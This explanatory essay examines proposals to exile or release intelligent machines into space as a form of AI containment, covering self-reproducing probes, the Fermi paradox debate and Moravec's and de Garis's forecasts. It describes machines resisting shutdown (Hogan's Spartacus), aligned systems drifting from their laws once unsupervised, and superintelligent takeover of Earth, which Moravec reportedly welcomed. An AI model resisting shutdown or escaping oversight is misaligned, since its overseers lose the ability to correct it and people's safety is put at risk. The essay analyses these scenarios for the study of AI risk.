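# Sending intelligent machines into deep space before they surpass humans

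## What the proposal says and what distance in space amounts to

The proposal to send intelligent machines into deep space is meant to protect people from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by putting distance between the two. Its supporters would launch a thinking machine on a spacecraft while people can still outthink it. Few writers set out the whole plan, but parts of it appear in engineering papers on interstellar probes, forecasts by AI researchers, articles on why astronomers hear nothing from other civilisations, blog posts, forum threads and a good deal of science fiction.

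Assembled, the pieces make a sequence:

1. People recognise that a machine has become intelligent.
2. They launch it before it surpasses them.
3. It travels until it is too far away to do harm.

Every step of the proposal leaves something open. The first needs a threshold at which a machine counts as intelligent. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, count a system as generally intelligent if it performs a broad range of cognitive tasks about as well as people do, or better. *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019), a Centauri Dreams blog post about their paper, quotes the definition in full. The proposal requires launching a machine after it matches people but before it surpasses them, and this definition does not separate the two stages.

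The launch would have to happen between those two points, which could be close together. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told a 2017 summit that he expected AI to match human intelligence within a few decades and to become superhuman "very soon after that".

The third step requires choosing how far to send the machines. Writers on the subject have suggested destinations ranging from the Moon to other stars, the nearest of which is about a hundred million times as far away as the Moon.

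### The basic terms

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would be better than the best physicists at physics, the best negotiators at bargaining, and the best engineers at designing its own successor. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) expects such systems to outpace human oversight quickly once they pass the human level. Anyone who shares that expectation will want to launch the machines before that point.

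A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers did not intend and would not accept, which it can do without malice. A common example is a machine whose only task is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. More computing power improves its chances, so it turns everything within reach, including cities, into computers. Garrett similarly worries that a superintelligence that puts computational efficiency first might treat people as a nuisance because they use up energy and space.

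Containment means limiting what a system can reach or affect, whatever its aims. For example, an engineer can run a program on a computer with no network connection. Trying to give the program better aims is called alignment. Sending a machine into deep space is a form of containment that relies on distance instead of physical barriers. It makes sense mainly for someone who doubts that alignment will work, since a machine with the right aims could safely stay on Earth.

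The weights are the stored numbers, often many billions of them, that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the model performs well, and the result is a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and anyone who also has enough suitable computers can run the model. Launching an AI therefore means launching computers that hold one copy of its weights, and critics of the plan ask about the other copies. In Stephen Baxter's story "Star Call", which Centauri Dreams quotes, the mind aboard the starship is the third of four copies, and one of the others stays at a NASA research centre as a backup.

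### Four forms of the idea

Writers use much the same language for four different things, so an argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

Exile means sending a machine away from Earth so that it cannot harm people, whether or not it agrees. *Preventing Existential Threat from Artificial Superintelligence* (alby13, 2025) gives a plain example, though it carries little authority because it is a personal blog post written with help from AI. It proposes moving a superintelligence to the Moon, powering it with a small nuclear reactor and restricting it to a data link that people monitor from Earth. It would also keep the machine away from lunar soil and ice, in case the machine made tools or engines out of them. The machine is already a superintelligence when it leaves, and the post includes the third step of the plan but not the second.

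Release means letting a machine go into space to pursue its own aims, with no further control over it. Hein and Baxter describe a spacecraft that comes close to this, which they call a "Philosopher" probe. It would have no fixed mission. It would explore, use whatever materials it found, and form and test its own hypotheses. In the most ambitious version, it could rewrite its own code and set its own goals. The concept comes from mission design and is meant for exploration, not for getting rid of a dangerous machine.

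A third possibility is to build or test the machine off Earth, so that it never has to leave. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) describes a thought experiment of this kind, in which a message from another civilisation contains an AI program. A small government group wants to run the program with the utmost care, so it builds a computer in a box on the Moon and keeps remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. The group runs the AI in order to talk to it, and the distance is a laboratory precaution.

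In the last form, the machine itself chooses to leave. Schmidhuber's speech is a clear case. He expects AIs to work out that most resources lie outside the "thin film" of Earth's biosphere, to set their own goals and to expand where people cannot follow. His forecast involves no human decision to launch them. He presents the expansion as a grand step in the history of the universe and does not suggest that it would keep anyone safe.

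We can sort most cases by asking who decides that the machine leaves and whether anybody controls it afterwards. In the case of Baxter's fictional starship mind, people planned the mission, built the ship and made the four copies, and the ship reports back to Earth. This is not the kind of departure that Schmidhuber has in mind, even though the machine says that it volunteered, chose its path freely and will not come home. Its consent may still matter a great deal morally.

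### The reasons people give

Five reasons come up again and again:

- Garrett argues that the threat to people's survival eases as soon as they and AI no longer share the same limited space.
- Distance buys time to prepare, since a machine on the Moon would need advanced engines to come back and alby13 expects people to detect them.
- A machine that lives elsewhere does not compete for Earth's resources, a danger that Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, sees in any superintelligence that acts on the physical world.
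- Exile is an alternative to destroying the machine, which matters if, on the common worry that Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, takes up, many goals would give an advanced AI a reason to stop people from turning it off.
- Machines suit space, because they need no air, zero gravity does not disorient them and engineers can easily shield them from radiation, as the journalist Charles Platt put it in a passage that Elon University reproduces, in line with the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecasts.

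Most of these writers were arguing for something else. Garrett writes about the "Great Filter", a hypothetical barrier that stops civilisations before they spread among the stars, and he suspects that AI is the barrier. He proposes regulation on Earth and human settlements on several planets, so that if AI destroys one settlement, the others survive and learn from the failure. In his plan people move away, and the machine can stay where it is. He adds that separate outposts could serve as test beds for different stages of AI development, which again treats space as a laboratory and doesn't involve banishing AI.

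Ellery concludes that people should develop space technology quickly, while they still have the chance. Conitzer considers making shutdown the machine's primary goal, which would remove its motive to resist and much of the need for an alternative. Platt thought robots would move some operations off Earth to get cheap materials and escape regulation, and he counted this as a potential hazard. The fitness of machines for space has also been used to support a different conclusion. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found four speakers who argue that AI could carry life from Earth, or at least a human legacy, into space. Part of their case is that machines can hibernate and repair themselves. They see AI as an heir, and their argument holds even if biological humans die.

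People who want a superintelligence in space for the sake of peace with humanity write mostly on blogs and forums, and some of them worry about the machine's safety as much as about ours. *Can AI guide humanity without controlling it?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes putting a superintelligence on a self-sustaining vessel because political or military powers on Earth might turn it into a weapon. Another LessWrong post, *Can people explain to me in layman's terms how I can help*, predicts that a superintelligence would choose deep space for itself, as the safest place, instead of having to be sent there. This prediction assumes that the superintelligence is peaceful.

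### How far away is far away

Two measures of distance matter for the plan. Light delay is the time a radio signal takes to cross the distance, and it limits how soon information such as orders, warnings, conversation and files can arrive. Travel time is how long anything with mass, such as a probe, a weapon or a repair crew, takes to make the trip.

The distances, delays and actual flights in the table come from NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, except the Mars distances, which are calculated from the delays. The travel times to Mars and to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, assume a straight path at 17 kilometres per second, the speed of Voyager 1, the most distant human-made object. A real craft would follow a curved path around the Sun to reach Mars, so the Mars travel time shows only the scale.

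| Place | Distance from Earth | One-way light delay | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,400 km | 1.3 seconds | about 3 days (Artemis II crew) |
| Mars | about 54 to 396 million km | 3 to 22 minutes | about 5 weeks to 9 months at 17 km/s |
| Neptune | 4.5 billion km | 4 hours 10 minutes | 12 years (Voyager 2) |
| Voyager 1 on 18 November 2026 | 25.9 billion km | 24 hours | 49 years |
| Proxima Centauri | 40.15 trillion km | 4.24 years | about 75,000 years at 17 km/s |

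The gap between the two right-hand columns grows quickly. A machine orbiting Neptune would take years to travel to Earth, but a signal carrying its software would arrive in about four hours. Schmidhuber describes the extreme case, in which AIs spread through the galaxy by radio at the speed of light. Software can do this wherever a receiver and a suitable computer are already in place.

Voyager 1 shows what these numbers mean in practice. It left Earth in 1977 and is now more than one light-day away, the distance light covers in 24 hours. Gohd (2026), in *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone*, reported the crossing on the day it happened, but NASA could not confirm it until the next day because the signal was still on its way. According to Head Topics' *Voyager 1 Becomes First Spacecraft to Reach One Light-Day from Earth*, the probe had stopped sending scientific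 and engineering data a week earlier, and controllers were still looking for the cause. Any command they try takes a day to arrive, and they wait another day to learn whether it worked.

One light-day is also a very short distance by interstellar standards. Voyager 1 travels at about 61,000 kilometres per hour, or 17 kilometres per second. At that speed, it would take roughly 17,600 years to cover one light-year, which is 9.46 trillion kilometres. The probe's journey so far gives a similar estimate, since it took 49 years to cover one light-day, and 365 times that is about 18,000 years.

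Proxima Centauri is 4.24 light-years away, which is why the table gives 75,000 years. Voyager 1 is actually heading towards a different star, Gliese 445, which is more than 17 light-years from Earth. NASA expects the probe to pass within about 1.7 light-years of that star in 40,000 years. Voyager 1 will cover only about 2.3 light-years in that time, so most of the approach comes from the star's own motion.

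Light delay also determines how much control people could keep. A question and its answer take 2.6 seconds in total between Earth and the Moon, so the close supervision that alby13 describes is at least possible in principle there. The round trip takes more than eight hours at Neptune and about eight and a half years at Proxima Centauri. Hein and Baxter conclude that a spacecraft at interstellar distances must be highly autonomous because it cannot wait for instructions. Exile therefore gradually becomes release as the machine gets further away. People may decide at launch to keep supervising it, but somewhere beyond the planets this stops being practical.

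## Self-reproducing probes and the first case against releasing them, up to 1983

If a machine sent beyond the planets can mine ore, refine metal and assemble parts, it can build a copy of itself, and the copy can build another. Around 1980 engineers drew up the first detailed designs for such a self-reproducing probe, which many writers call a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann. They wanted to explore the Galaxy without paying for every spacecraft. By 1983 astronomers were asking whether any sensible civilisation would launch one.

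### How a machine copies itself

Von Neumann described how a machine could copy itself without needing an endless series of descriptions, as Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) recount in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The series seems unavoidable because the machine needs a complete description of itself to work from, and that description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on. Von Neumann's machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and has a memory tape of instructions. It first follows the instructions, picking out parts and joining them until it has built a second machine with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank one without acting on the contents. Because the tape is copied this way, it has to describe only the machine and not itself.

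A real probe would find no spare parts waiting for it and would have to start from rock and gas. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, worked out what that would take. He enlarged the design of Project Daedalus, a British study of an uncrewed flight past Barnard's Star, about six light-years away. His probe works like this:

1. It leaves Jupiter's orbit with a mass of 10.7 million tonnes, 94 per cent of it fusion fuel. It reaches 12 per cent of the speed of light and, about 50 years after launch, brakes into orbit around a small moon of a giant planet.
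2. A 443-tonne "seed" lands on the moon. Some of its robots dig and refine ore, while others float in the planet's atmosphere and collect fuel.
3. For 500 years the seed builds more of its own machinery, until it has become a factory of 346,000 tonnes.
4. The factory spends another 500 years building one complete new probe with a new seed on board.
5. The new probe leaves for another star, carrying six memory stores that hold the plans for everything.

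Without the third step, Freitas calculated, the seed would need 390,000 years to build the new probe with only the tools it had brought. Growing into a factory first cuts this to 1,000 years. The seed doubles in mass about every 52 years and becomes the factory in fewer than ten doublings. If the seed grew for 1,000 years instead of 500, the factory could build three probes every two years.

Freitas's probes needed computers at least ten times as complex as those on Daedalus, which were already supposed to adjust their own operating goals and have something like intuition. He expected each probe to become an independent agent once it had left, which makes his proposal a case of release.

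Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration*, found that self-reproducing probes outperform single-use ones only in searches of more than 1,000 stars, at distances beyond 100 light-years. Someone who just wants a dangerous machine to be far away therefore has no reason to give it a seed factory. But a clever enough machine might work out how to build one from nearby materials, so alby13's plan for a lunar exile keeps the machine away from soil and ice.

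### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara applied the same idea to the Moon. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the proceedings, whose *Feasibility* section describes a 100-tonne seed, very roughly the payload four Apollo missions could have landed there. After a year of unpacking, the seed would be a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. From then on it would make 100 tonnes of its own components every year, enough for one copy.

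These round figures are partly assumptions, and the team called them crude estimates. It chose 100 tonnes as a value between Freitas's interstellar seed and earlier estimates for lunar factories that could copy only part of themselves. It used one year as a working figure for the replication time, then checked that the masses and power needs of the subsystems roughly fitted.

The team wrote that production could reach about a million tonnes a year within ten years, but its table gives that result only if all the existing factories cooperate on each new one. If each factory builds its own copy, output after ten years is 51,200 tonnes a year, about a twenty-fourth as much.

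The lunar factory would be close enough for people on Earth to control. The team considered letting operators run it remotely, and in one of the team's two designs, outside commands could override a factory's control of itself and its copies at any time. Freitas's probe would be much too far away for people to control it in either way.

The team worried most about closure, its term for whether a factory can make every part, supply all the energy and handle all the information needed to build itself. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put material closure at 90 to 96 per cent. Earth would have to send the rest, mainly light items that are hard to make, such as microchips and ball bearings, which engineers nicknamed "vitamin parts".

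Incomplete closure is a nuisance for engineers but could help anyone who wants to contain the machines. If 4 to 10 per cent of every copy has to come from Earth, ten doublings require between about 4,000 and 10,000 tonnes of shipments, which people can stop sending. A probe that leaves with a fixed stock of chips can make only a limited number of copies. This would limit a machine that follows a fixed plan, but a superintelligence would have an obvious reason to learn to make chips.

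### From a hundred tonnes to a planet

After *n* doublings, a 100-tonne seed has become 100 × 2ⁿ tonnes of machinery. Mercury has a mass of about 3.3 × 10²⁰ tonnes, which is 3.3 × 10¹⁸ times the mass of the seed. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is about 61.5, so the machinery would outweigh the planet after 62 doublings.

| Doublings | Mass of machinery | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 tonnes | NASA's lunar seed |
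| 12 | 410,000 tonnes | slightly more than Freitas's full-grown factory |
| 31 | 215 billion tonnes | a rocky asteroid 5 or 6 km across |
| 36 | 6.9 trillion tonnes | would need most of the sunlight that falls on Mercury |
| 62 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ tonnes | more than the planet Mercury |

This takes 62 years at NASA's rate of one doubling a year, after a first year of setting up, and about 3,200 years at Freitas's rate. Either way, nearly all the visible growth comes at the end. Halfway through the doublings, the machinery has less than a billionth of Mercury's mass, and the last doubling accounts for half of the total. People who planned to watch from Earth and intervene if the growth got out of control would have to act while there was still very little to see.

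No real factory could keep up this pace throughout, because it would run out of ground. About three billion of NASA's seeds would cover the entire Moon, and a single seed's descendants would pass that number on the 32nd doubling. Before then, factories in the middle of a cluster would have no free ground beside them, so the cluster would grow only at its outer edge. The team thought internal transport routes could delay this problem for a while.

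Energy runs out soon afterwards. Each seed needs about two megawatts, so after roughly 36 doublings the factories would need all the sunlight that reaches Mercury, even with perfect solar cells. To continue, they would have to put solar collectors in space, a step Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg included in their 2013 expansion estimates. The first half of the count is therefore plausible on paper, but the second half requires a very different kind of industry from factories on the ground.

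The need for ore limits growth only modestly. In Freitas's design, the factory digs through about 60 billion tonnes of moon rock to make 560,000 tonnes of probe hardware, or more than 100,000 tonnes of rock per tonne of hardware, because some of the metals it needs are very rare. If the same ratio held on Mercury, growth would stop after about 45 doublings instead of 62. Freitas also thought that designers could reduce the ratio to between 100 and 1,000 by using more common elements.

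Copying errors might stop the probes from reproducing or change later generations. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, discussed recent claims that such probes must fail after a certain number of generations, before getting far. Freitas had considered the opposite danger, that errors would produce probes better at reproducing than the original. Using a mutation rate typical of living things, he estimated that significant evolution would take about a billion years. He thought exploring the whole Galaxy would take only about ten million, so the first waves of probes would stay much as their makers had designed them.

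This is reassuring only about accidental changes, because an intelligent machine that can rewrite its own plans does not have to wait for a beneficial mutation. Freitas pointed out that probes could meet, compare their memory stores and edit them deliberately, and he expected evolution to go much faster if they did.

### Why none are here

The physicist Frank Tipler used self-reproducing probes to argue that humans are alone. According to Science Frontiers' *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982), his argument appeared in *Physics Today* in April 1981 as "Extraterrestrial Beings Do Not Exist". If an advanced civilisation built one such probe, about 37 doublings would produce one for every star in a galaxy of 100 billion, so travel time limits the spread far more than construction does. Even Freitas's figure of ten million years is only about a thousandth of the Galaxy's age, so any probes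 launched by another civilisation should have reached us by now. Since none have been found, Tipler concluded that no other civilisation exists.

The argument is strong because it assumes little. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), a single civilisation that decides to send probes is enough. Using machines also removed an earlier objection. Ornstein noted in a letter to *Physics Today* that Tipler had used them to replace the humanlike colonists of previous versions, who were fragile and expensive to keep alive.

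Tipler's machines were about as intelligent as people, yet he assumed their makers would stay in control of them. People who want to send a dangerous AI into space fear that this assumption is false.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (1983). They argued that Tipler had underestimated how fast the probes would multiply. At a realistic rate, probes from an old civilisation should by now have begun to consume most of the mass in the Galaxy. Any intelligent species would foresee this, so it would never build such probes and would try to destroy any it found. The absence of probes would then show that civilisations are careful, and many civilisations could still exist.

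The first half of this reply explains why we see no probes only if almost every civilisation is prudent. Suppose a thousand civilisations reach the necessary technology and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, the chance that all hold back falls to about 1 in 23,000.

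A defender of Sagan and Newman could object that these chances are not independent. Every builder faces the same danger, first at home, so the reasoning that persuades one civilisation should persuade the others. This strengthens their case, but it assumes that every civilisation sees the danger. Freitas calculated that a factory could launch 10 to 100 offspring using only a negligible share of a planetary system's material. A careful civilisation could accept such a calculation, limit the number of copies, and launch its probes believing them safe. Safety would then depend on that limit surviving in every copy.

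The second half of the reply, destroying probes on sight, can work even if some civilisations are imprudent, as long as someone is close enough to catch the first launch before the probes spread. Freitas thought that people would destroy an alien probe copying itself on one of Jupiter's moons, and would see it as one of the "technological cancers" that the physicist Freeman Dyson had written about. But a police force for the whole Galaxy would have to spread at least as fast as the probes it hunted. The obvious way to do that is to use self-reproducing machines, which the prudent civilisations refuse to build.

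In 1983, Freitas argued that both sides had exaggerated what such probes could do and that more modest ones could be operating without our noticing. His own factory would leave a ring-shaped pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius on a small moon, which would be easy to miss if nobody had looked closely at that moon. If he was right, our failure to find probes is much weaker evidence than either Tipler or Sagan and Newman needed.

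Sagan and Newman's explanation for why we see no sign of other civilisations is shaky, but their advice to a single civilisation is much stronger. The reason not to release a machine that multiplies without limit is the damage it could do, and that reason holds whatever anyone else in the Galaxy has decided.

### Berserkers

In "The Great Silence", also from 1983, the astronomer David Brin took seriously the possibility that self-reproducing probes exist and destroy civilisations. He observed that this fits all the facts, and that it needs to happen only once to determine the state of the whole Galaxy, whereas Sagan and Newman's explanation requires nearly universal restraint. In his account, the machines would kill each species soon after it discovered radio, which would explain why nobody is transmitting.

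The idea is now called the Berserker hypothesis, after the stories Fred Saberhagen began publishing in 1963 about machines that hunt down living things. Saberhagen's warships cannot copy themselves, but automated shipyards build more of them, so the fleet as a whole reproduces.

One difficulty for the hypothesis is that we are still here after using radio for more than a century. Any destroyers would have to be too far away to have arrived yet, or slower to act than Brin's scenario suggests. Armstrong and Sandberg argued in 2013 that even slowly multiplying destroyers would very probably have reached us already. There is no direct evidence for such machines, and Brin described them as a possibility he could not rule out.

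Still, the hypothesis raises a problem that arguments for exile tend to leave out. Sending a dangerous machine to another star may protect the people who launch it, but it endangers anyone living there. The machine might also come back. In "The Changeling", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, an Earth probe acquires the aim of sterilising whatever is imperfect and kills everything it meets on its way home.

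### Testing the machine before trusting it

Freitas considered testing his probe with a full rehearsal in our own Solar System before releasing it. The rehearsal would reveal faults in the design, and any successful copies would be extra starships. But it would also use up part of the Solar System and take about a thousand years. In the *Applications* part of its report, NASA's study group suggests that lunar factories could build isolated "hot lab" modules for dangerous experiments with explosives, radioactive substances and engineered organisms, but it does not list intelligent machines among them.

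An isolated laboratory of this kind had already appeared in James Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979). In the novel, people are considering an upgrade that would let TITAN, the computer network that serves the whole Earth, make far more of its own decisions. They first try the idea on Janus, a space station run by an AI named Spartacus. According to a reader's review on LibraryThing, the scientists give Spartacus a strong survival instinct and then set out to provoke it.

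One chapter, which Baen has put online, lays out the test. The crew will cut the power to one of Spartacus's main processing centres and see whether the system finds a way round the break. Next they will cut the power at a switch that no software can bypass. If Spartacus sends repair drones to build a new connection, the crew will tear it out. If Spartacus tries to keep them away from the switch, they will force their way in with armed drones. As a last resort, the rules let them cut all power to Spartacus, while a separate fusion plant keeps the air and emergency services running for the several thousand people on board.

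Hogan's planners will count the test as a pass only if the humans can stop Spartacus by methods that would also work on Earth. If they can't, ships standing by will fire missiles at the station's solar dishes, and will do so automatically if they lose contact. This might save the crew, but the planners would still count it as a defeat, because nobody could deal with TITAN that way. Even a pass would reassure them only for some years, since later systems could be more capable. In the novel, the crew discover they cannot turn Spartacus off.

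Janus works as a laboratory because it is close enough to Earth for ships to reach it and for the crew to get away. But being this close also puts Earth within the machine's reach. According to the publisher's summary in Baen's *Cyber Rogues*, which reprints the novel, Spartacus might take the fight there.

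## Moravec's robots and de Garis's builders leave Earth, 1978 to 2008

The planners in Hogan's novel put a dangerous computer in space on purpose. Hans Moravec, who built robots first at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, expected intelligent machines to get there without anyone deciding to isolate them, because space is a cheap place for a machine to work. Hugo de Garis, a former physicist who designed artificial brains, expected the builders to leave as well, to get away from people who wanted to stop them. Both men wanted superhuman machines to exist and were not looking for a way to protect Earth. Both also tried to work out what would happen afterwards between ordinary people on Earth and a growing machine population elsewhere in the Solar System.

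### Space as a place of business

The first version of the forecast was based on cost. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, pointed out that Apollo had put people on the Moon for 40 billion dollars, while Viking had landed machines on Mars for one billion. People in space, unlike robots, need heavy equipment that imitates conditions on Earth. He therefore expected space factories to use more machinery per person than factories on Earth from the start, and to need fewer people as the machines improved, until they needed none. Solar-powered robots in the asteroid belt would mine and refine material and build more robots, and the system would grow for as long as new machines appeared faster than old ones wore out. Selling a small part of the output could make someone very rich.

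Moravec thought automation in space would be profitable even before machines were as capable as people. In his essay, robots leave Earth while they are still less capable than us and surpass us in space. The plan to send machines away requires the same order of events, which in his essay results from commerce without any plan. But robots in factories and homes on Earth keep improving too, so the departure of some machines leaves people no safer from the rest.

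He did not think anyone could stop technological development. If the United States gave it up, the country would lose to the Soviet military or to its trading partners. A country that sent its best machines into deep space while its rivals kept theirs at work would have the same problem. A worldwide halt, which he thought very unlikely, would only leave people helpless against the next asteroid or lethal virus. He therefore expected the machines to spread into the universe and leave us behind. The essay calls intelligent machines a threat to our existence because they would compete for our place in nature. It does not describe them returning from space to attack.

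Between the 1970s and 1988, Moravec pushed back his predicted date for human-level machines by more than fifty years. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile in *Wired*, quotes him recalling that in the 1970s he had hoped for them by the mid-1980s. In his 1978 essay he expected them by 2010, because he thought technology was repeating in steps of thirty years what evolution had done in steps of 300 million. In his book *Mind Children* (1988) he moved the date to 2040, as the writer Dike Blair notes in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*.

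### Tame companies and wild ones

*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) adds an account of the economy around the robots. In its forecast, general-purpose robots improve in four ten-year stages, and in the 2030s they can reason like people. Robots then take over running companies, and taxes on those companies support everybody else, so people can eventually be retired from birth.

People stay in charge because only they can vote, and because voters can decide what the companies want. Each corporate mind has large modules that reason, simulate and draw up plans, and much simpler ones that score the likely results as good or bad. The law goes into the simpler modules. A company built this way would have no wish to cheat, although it might interpret a rule creatively until people had tuned the wording. The design adds some containment in case this alignment fails. "Police" clauses would make the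 other companies cut off an offender or suppress it by force, and anti-trust clauses would split any company that grew too big. Platt objected that this second set of rules existed only to repair breaches of the first. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and said everything would depend on how people designed it.

Voters then put high taxes on large or dangerous plants, while competition forces companies to do research on a scale that needs such plants, so the companies move it off Earth. A company sends a small seed colony to an asteroid or a minor moon, where it grows into a research division. (Moravec thought our own Moon might be off limits, especially to anything that changed its appearance.) The division radios new designs to its parent and receives reports on what customers want. Platt adds that space factories could drop finished goods to Earth, and that the asteroid belt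 would have no rules on pollution, noise or safety.

Then an owner goes bankrupt, a normal result of the intense competition in this economy. The division in space has its own energy and materials, so it can carry on without an owner. At first it still has its built-in laws, but they deal mainly with people and taxes, so they rarely apply in the asteroid belt, which has neither. The machines also keep redesigning themselves, and no voters check what each redesign does to the laws. Moravec expected the laws to fade, and told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

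This argument is strong because it assumes neither malice nor a design error. The machine is well aligned when it leaves and stops being aligned because nobody supervises it. Anyone who proposes launching a machine while it still behaves well has to explain why the same thing would not happen to it. Voters could add a clause that hands an orphaned division to a new owner or shuts it down, but the clause would help only if the division still obeyed it and somebody could reach the asteroid to check.

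Moravec called these orphans "Exes", short for ex-companies, and used the same word for ex-humans. His rule for ex-humans is the closest he came to proposing exile. People on Earth may improve their health, strength and intelligence within broadly human limits. Anyone who wants to go further, for example by becoming a robot, has to give up the vote, the state income, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they get complete freedom in space and a payment large enough to set up a home there. They might be allowed to leave a copy behind, adjusted so that it prefers to stay.

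He proposed this as a compromise. If the law banned such transformations, some people would attempt them in secret, and he feared ugly confrontations when others found out. If the law allowed them on Earth, people of enormous power could trample the planet, perhaps by accident. He considered freely growing superintelligence "too dangerous for Earth" but thought the galaxy had room for it.

The rule requires people to leave Earth before they cross the limit, just as the plan to send machines away requires them to leave before they surpass humans. Once people have left, the limit no longer applies to them. But the rule covers only people. The robot companies are already far more intelligent than their customers, and they stay because the law is built into them. Moravec wanted superhuman ability off the planet only if it lacked built-in law.

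Distance does little to keep the two populations apart. The wild machines have no owners, customers or taxes to bring them back to Earth, and if they threaten it, the tame machines defend it. Moravec suggested that voters could widen the police clauses into a planetary defence. The safety of people on Earth would then depend on one group of superintelligent machines holding off another.

### Why the peace would end

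Moravec expected the wild machines to behave fairly well towards each other. They would live for a very long time and remember billions of acquaintances, so a cheat would soon run out of partners. Each would keep a rarely altered "constitution" of principles that had worked in the past, which for an ex-company would include much of the old corporate law. He told Platt that war would also be rare, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can eat what is left.

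These restraints work between near equals. The risk from a third party deters a long fight that weakens both sides, but would hardly deter a machine that could overrun a planet with little loss to itself. Reputation would protect people only if other machines cared how a possible partner had treated people. Some might, if they saw it as a sign of how that partner would treat them once they were weak. But the 1993 essay also predicts that faster neighbours will probably eat any machine that fails to keep up, and that the same may routinely happen to humans who stay too long on Earth before joining the Exes.

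Moravec expected machines in space to develop faster than the tame companies on Earth, because they would pay no taxes, obey few rules and face harder competition. Suppose Earth's defenders start out a thousand times stronger than the wild machines and double their strength every two years, while the wild machines double theirs every year. The defenders' lead then halves every two years and is gone after about twenty. If both sides double at the same rate, the lead lasts. These numbers are only illustrative, but the lead eventually disappears whenever the wild machines grow at a steadily faster rate. To keep the peace, people would have to let Earth's defenders grow as fast as the wild machines, which would bring back to Earth the unrestrained race that the arrangement was meant to keep away.

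In the 1995 interview, the peace fails. The swarm uses up the materials and sunlight around it and turns itself into ever finer computing machinery, forming a glowing region of space that expands towards Earth. Its machines have outstripped their cousins on the planet and want the planet for themselves. Moravec told Platt that humanity would then not last long and that the takeover would be "swift and painless". He put the probability of his projection at 50 per cent or more without giving a calculation. He considered it a happy ending because the machines would be our descendants and would be interested enough in their origins to recreate us in simulation. Platt found critics who disagreed, including the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

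The interview with Blair, from a year or two earlier, arranges the same population differently. The robots nearest Earth are hemmed in by those further out, so they cannot expand and have to compete by thinking better. They turn themselves into almost pure computer, and the change spreads outwards from there. An excerpt from *The Age of Mind*, the book Moravec was then writing, has the resulting bubble travel as fast as any warning message and absorb the old Voyager spacecraft on its way, along with Exes who had left early for the stars. (The book finally appeared as *Robot* in 1999, with chapters called "The Age of Robots" and "The Age of Mind".)

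Taken literally, this means distance would give people almost no warning. Light from Neptune takes 250 minutes to reach Earth. Something that set out from there at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take about 252.5 minutes, so people would see it start two and a half minutes before it arrived. Nobody has shown how a machine could expand at such a speed, and this is the most speculative part of the forecast. The slower takeover in the *Wired* interview requires only the difference in growth rates. Later writers have argued about whether a machine with the whole Solar System to use would bother with Earth. Moravec gives little reason for expecting it to, beyond saying that the machines would be tempted.

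### Cosmists and Terrans

In Moravec's scenario, people mostly enjoy their retirement while the robots leave Earth. De Garis thought people would split over whether to build such machines and fight a war about it. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005, calls a machine with intelligence vastly above the human level an artilect, short for "artificial intellect". De Garis calls those in favour of building artilects Cosmists and those against Terrans.

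Cosmists argue that an artilect could explore and understand the universe as no person could, because human lives are short and the universe is enormous. They consider one artilect worth "a trillion trillion human beings", so they accept a serious risk to humanity in order to build one. Terrans reply that artilects might come to see people as pests, and that the only way to eliminate the risk is never to build them. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains. De Garis thought Terrans would not distinguish them from Cosmists, because a few cubic millimetres of this machinery would do nearly all of a Cyborg's thinking.

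De Garis considered himself a Cosmist at heart, but he wrote to warn people. When he asked lecture audiences to vote, they usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend a talk on godlike machines are not representative of the public, and he expected most people to side with the Terrans once they were frightened.

The Terrans' best argument comes from how de Garis built his artificial brains. He had a program develop the circuits by making random changes, testing the results, keeping the best and repeating the cycle, and he usually did not try to understand what came out. He believed that anything as complex as an artilect would have to be made the same way. Its builders could then not predict its behaviour from its structure, and the Terrans would not let them test it to find out, because the test itself could be disastrous.

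The gap between artilects and humans is much less certain than de Garis made it sound. His 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War*, which has the same title as the book, estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, signalling up to ten times a second. It estimates that an artilect the size of an asteroid would perform 10⁵², a trillion trillion trillion times as many. That figure assumes one bit stored on every atom, which de Garis expected by about 2020 but no manufacturer has come near. The comparison also uses raw switching speed, and de Garis acknowledges in the paper that speed does not produce intelligence without an understanding of how brains work.

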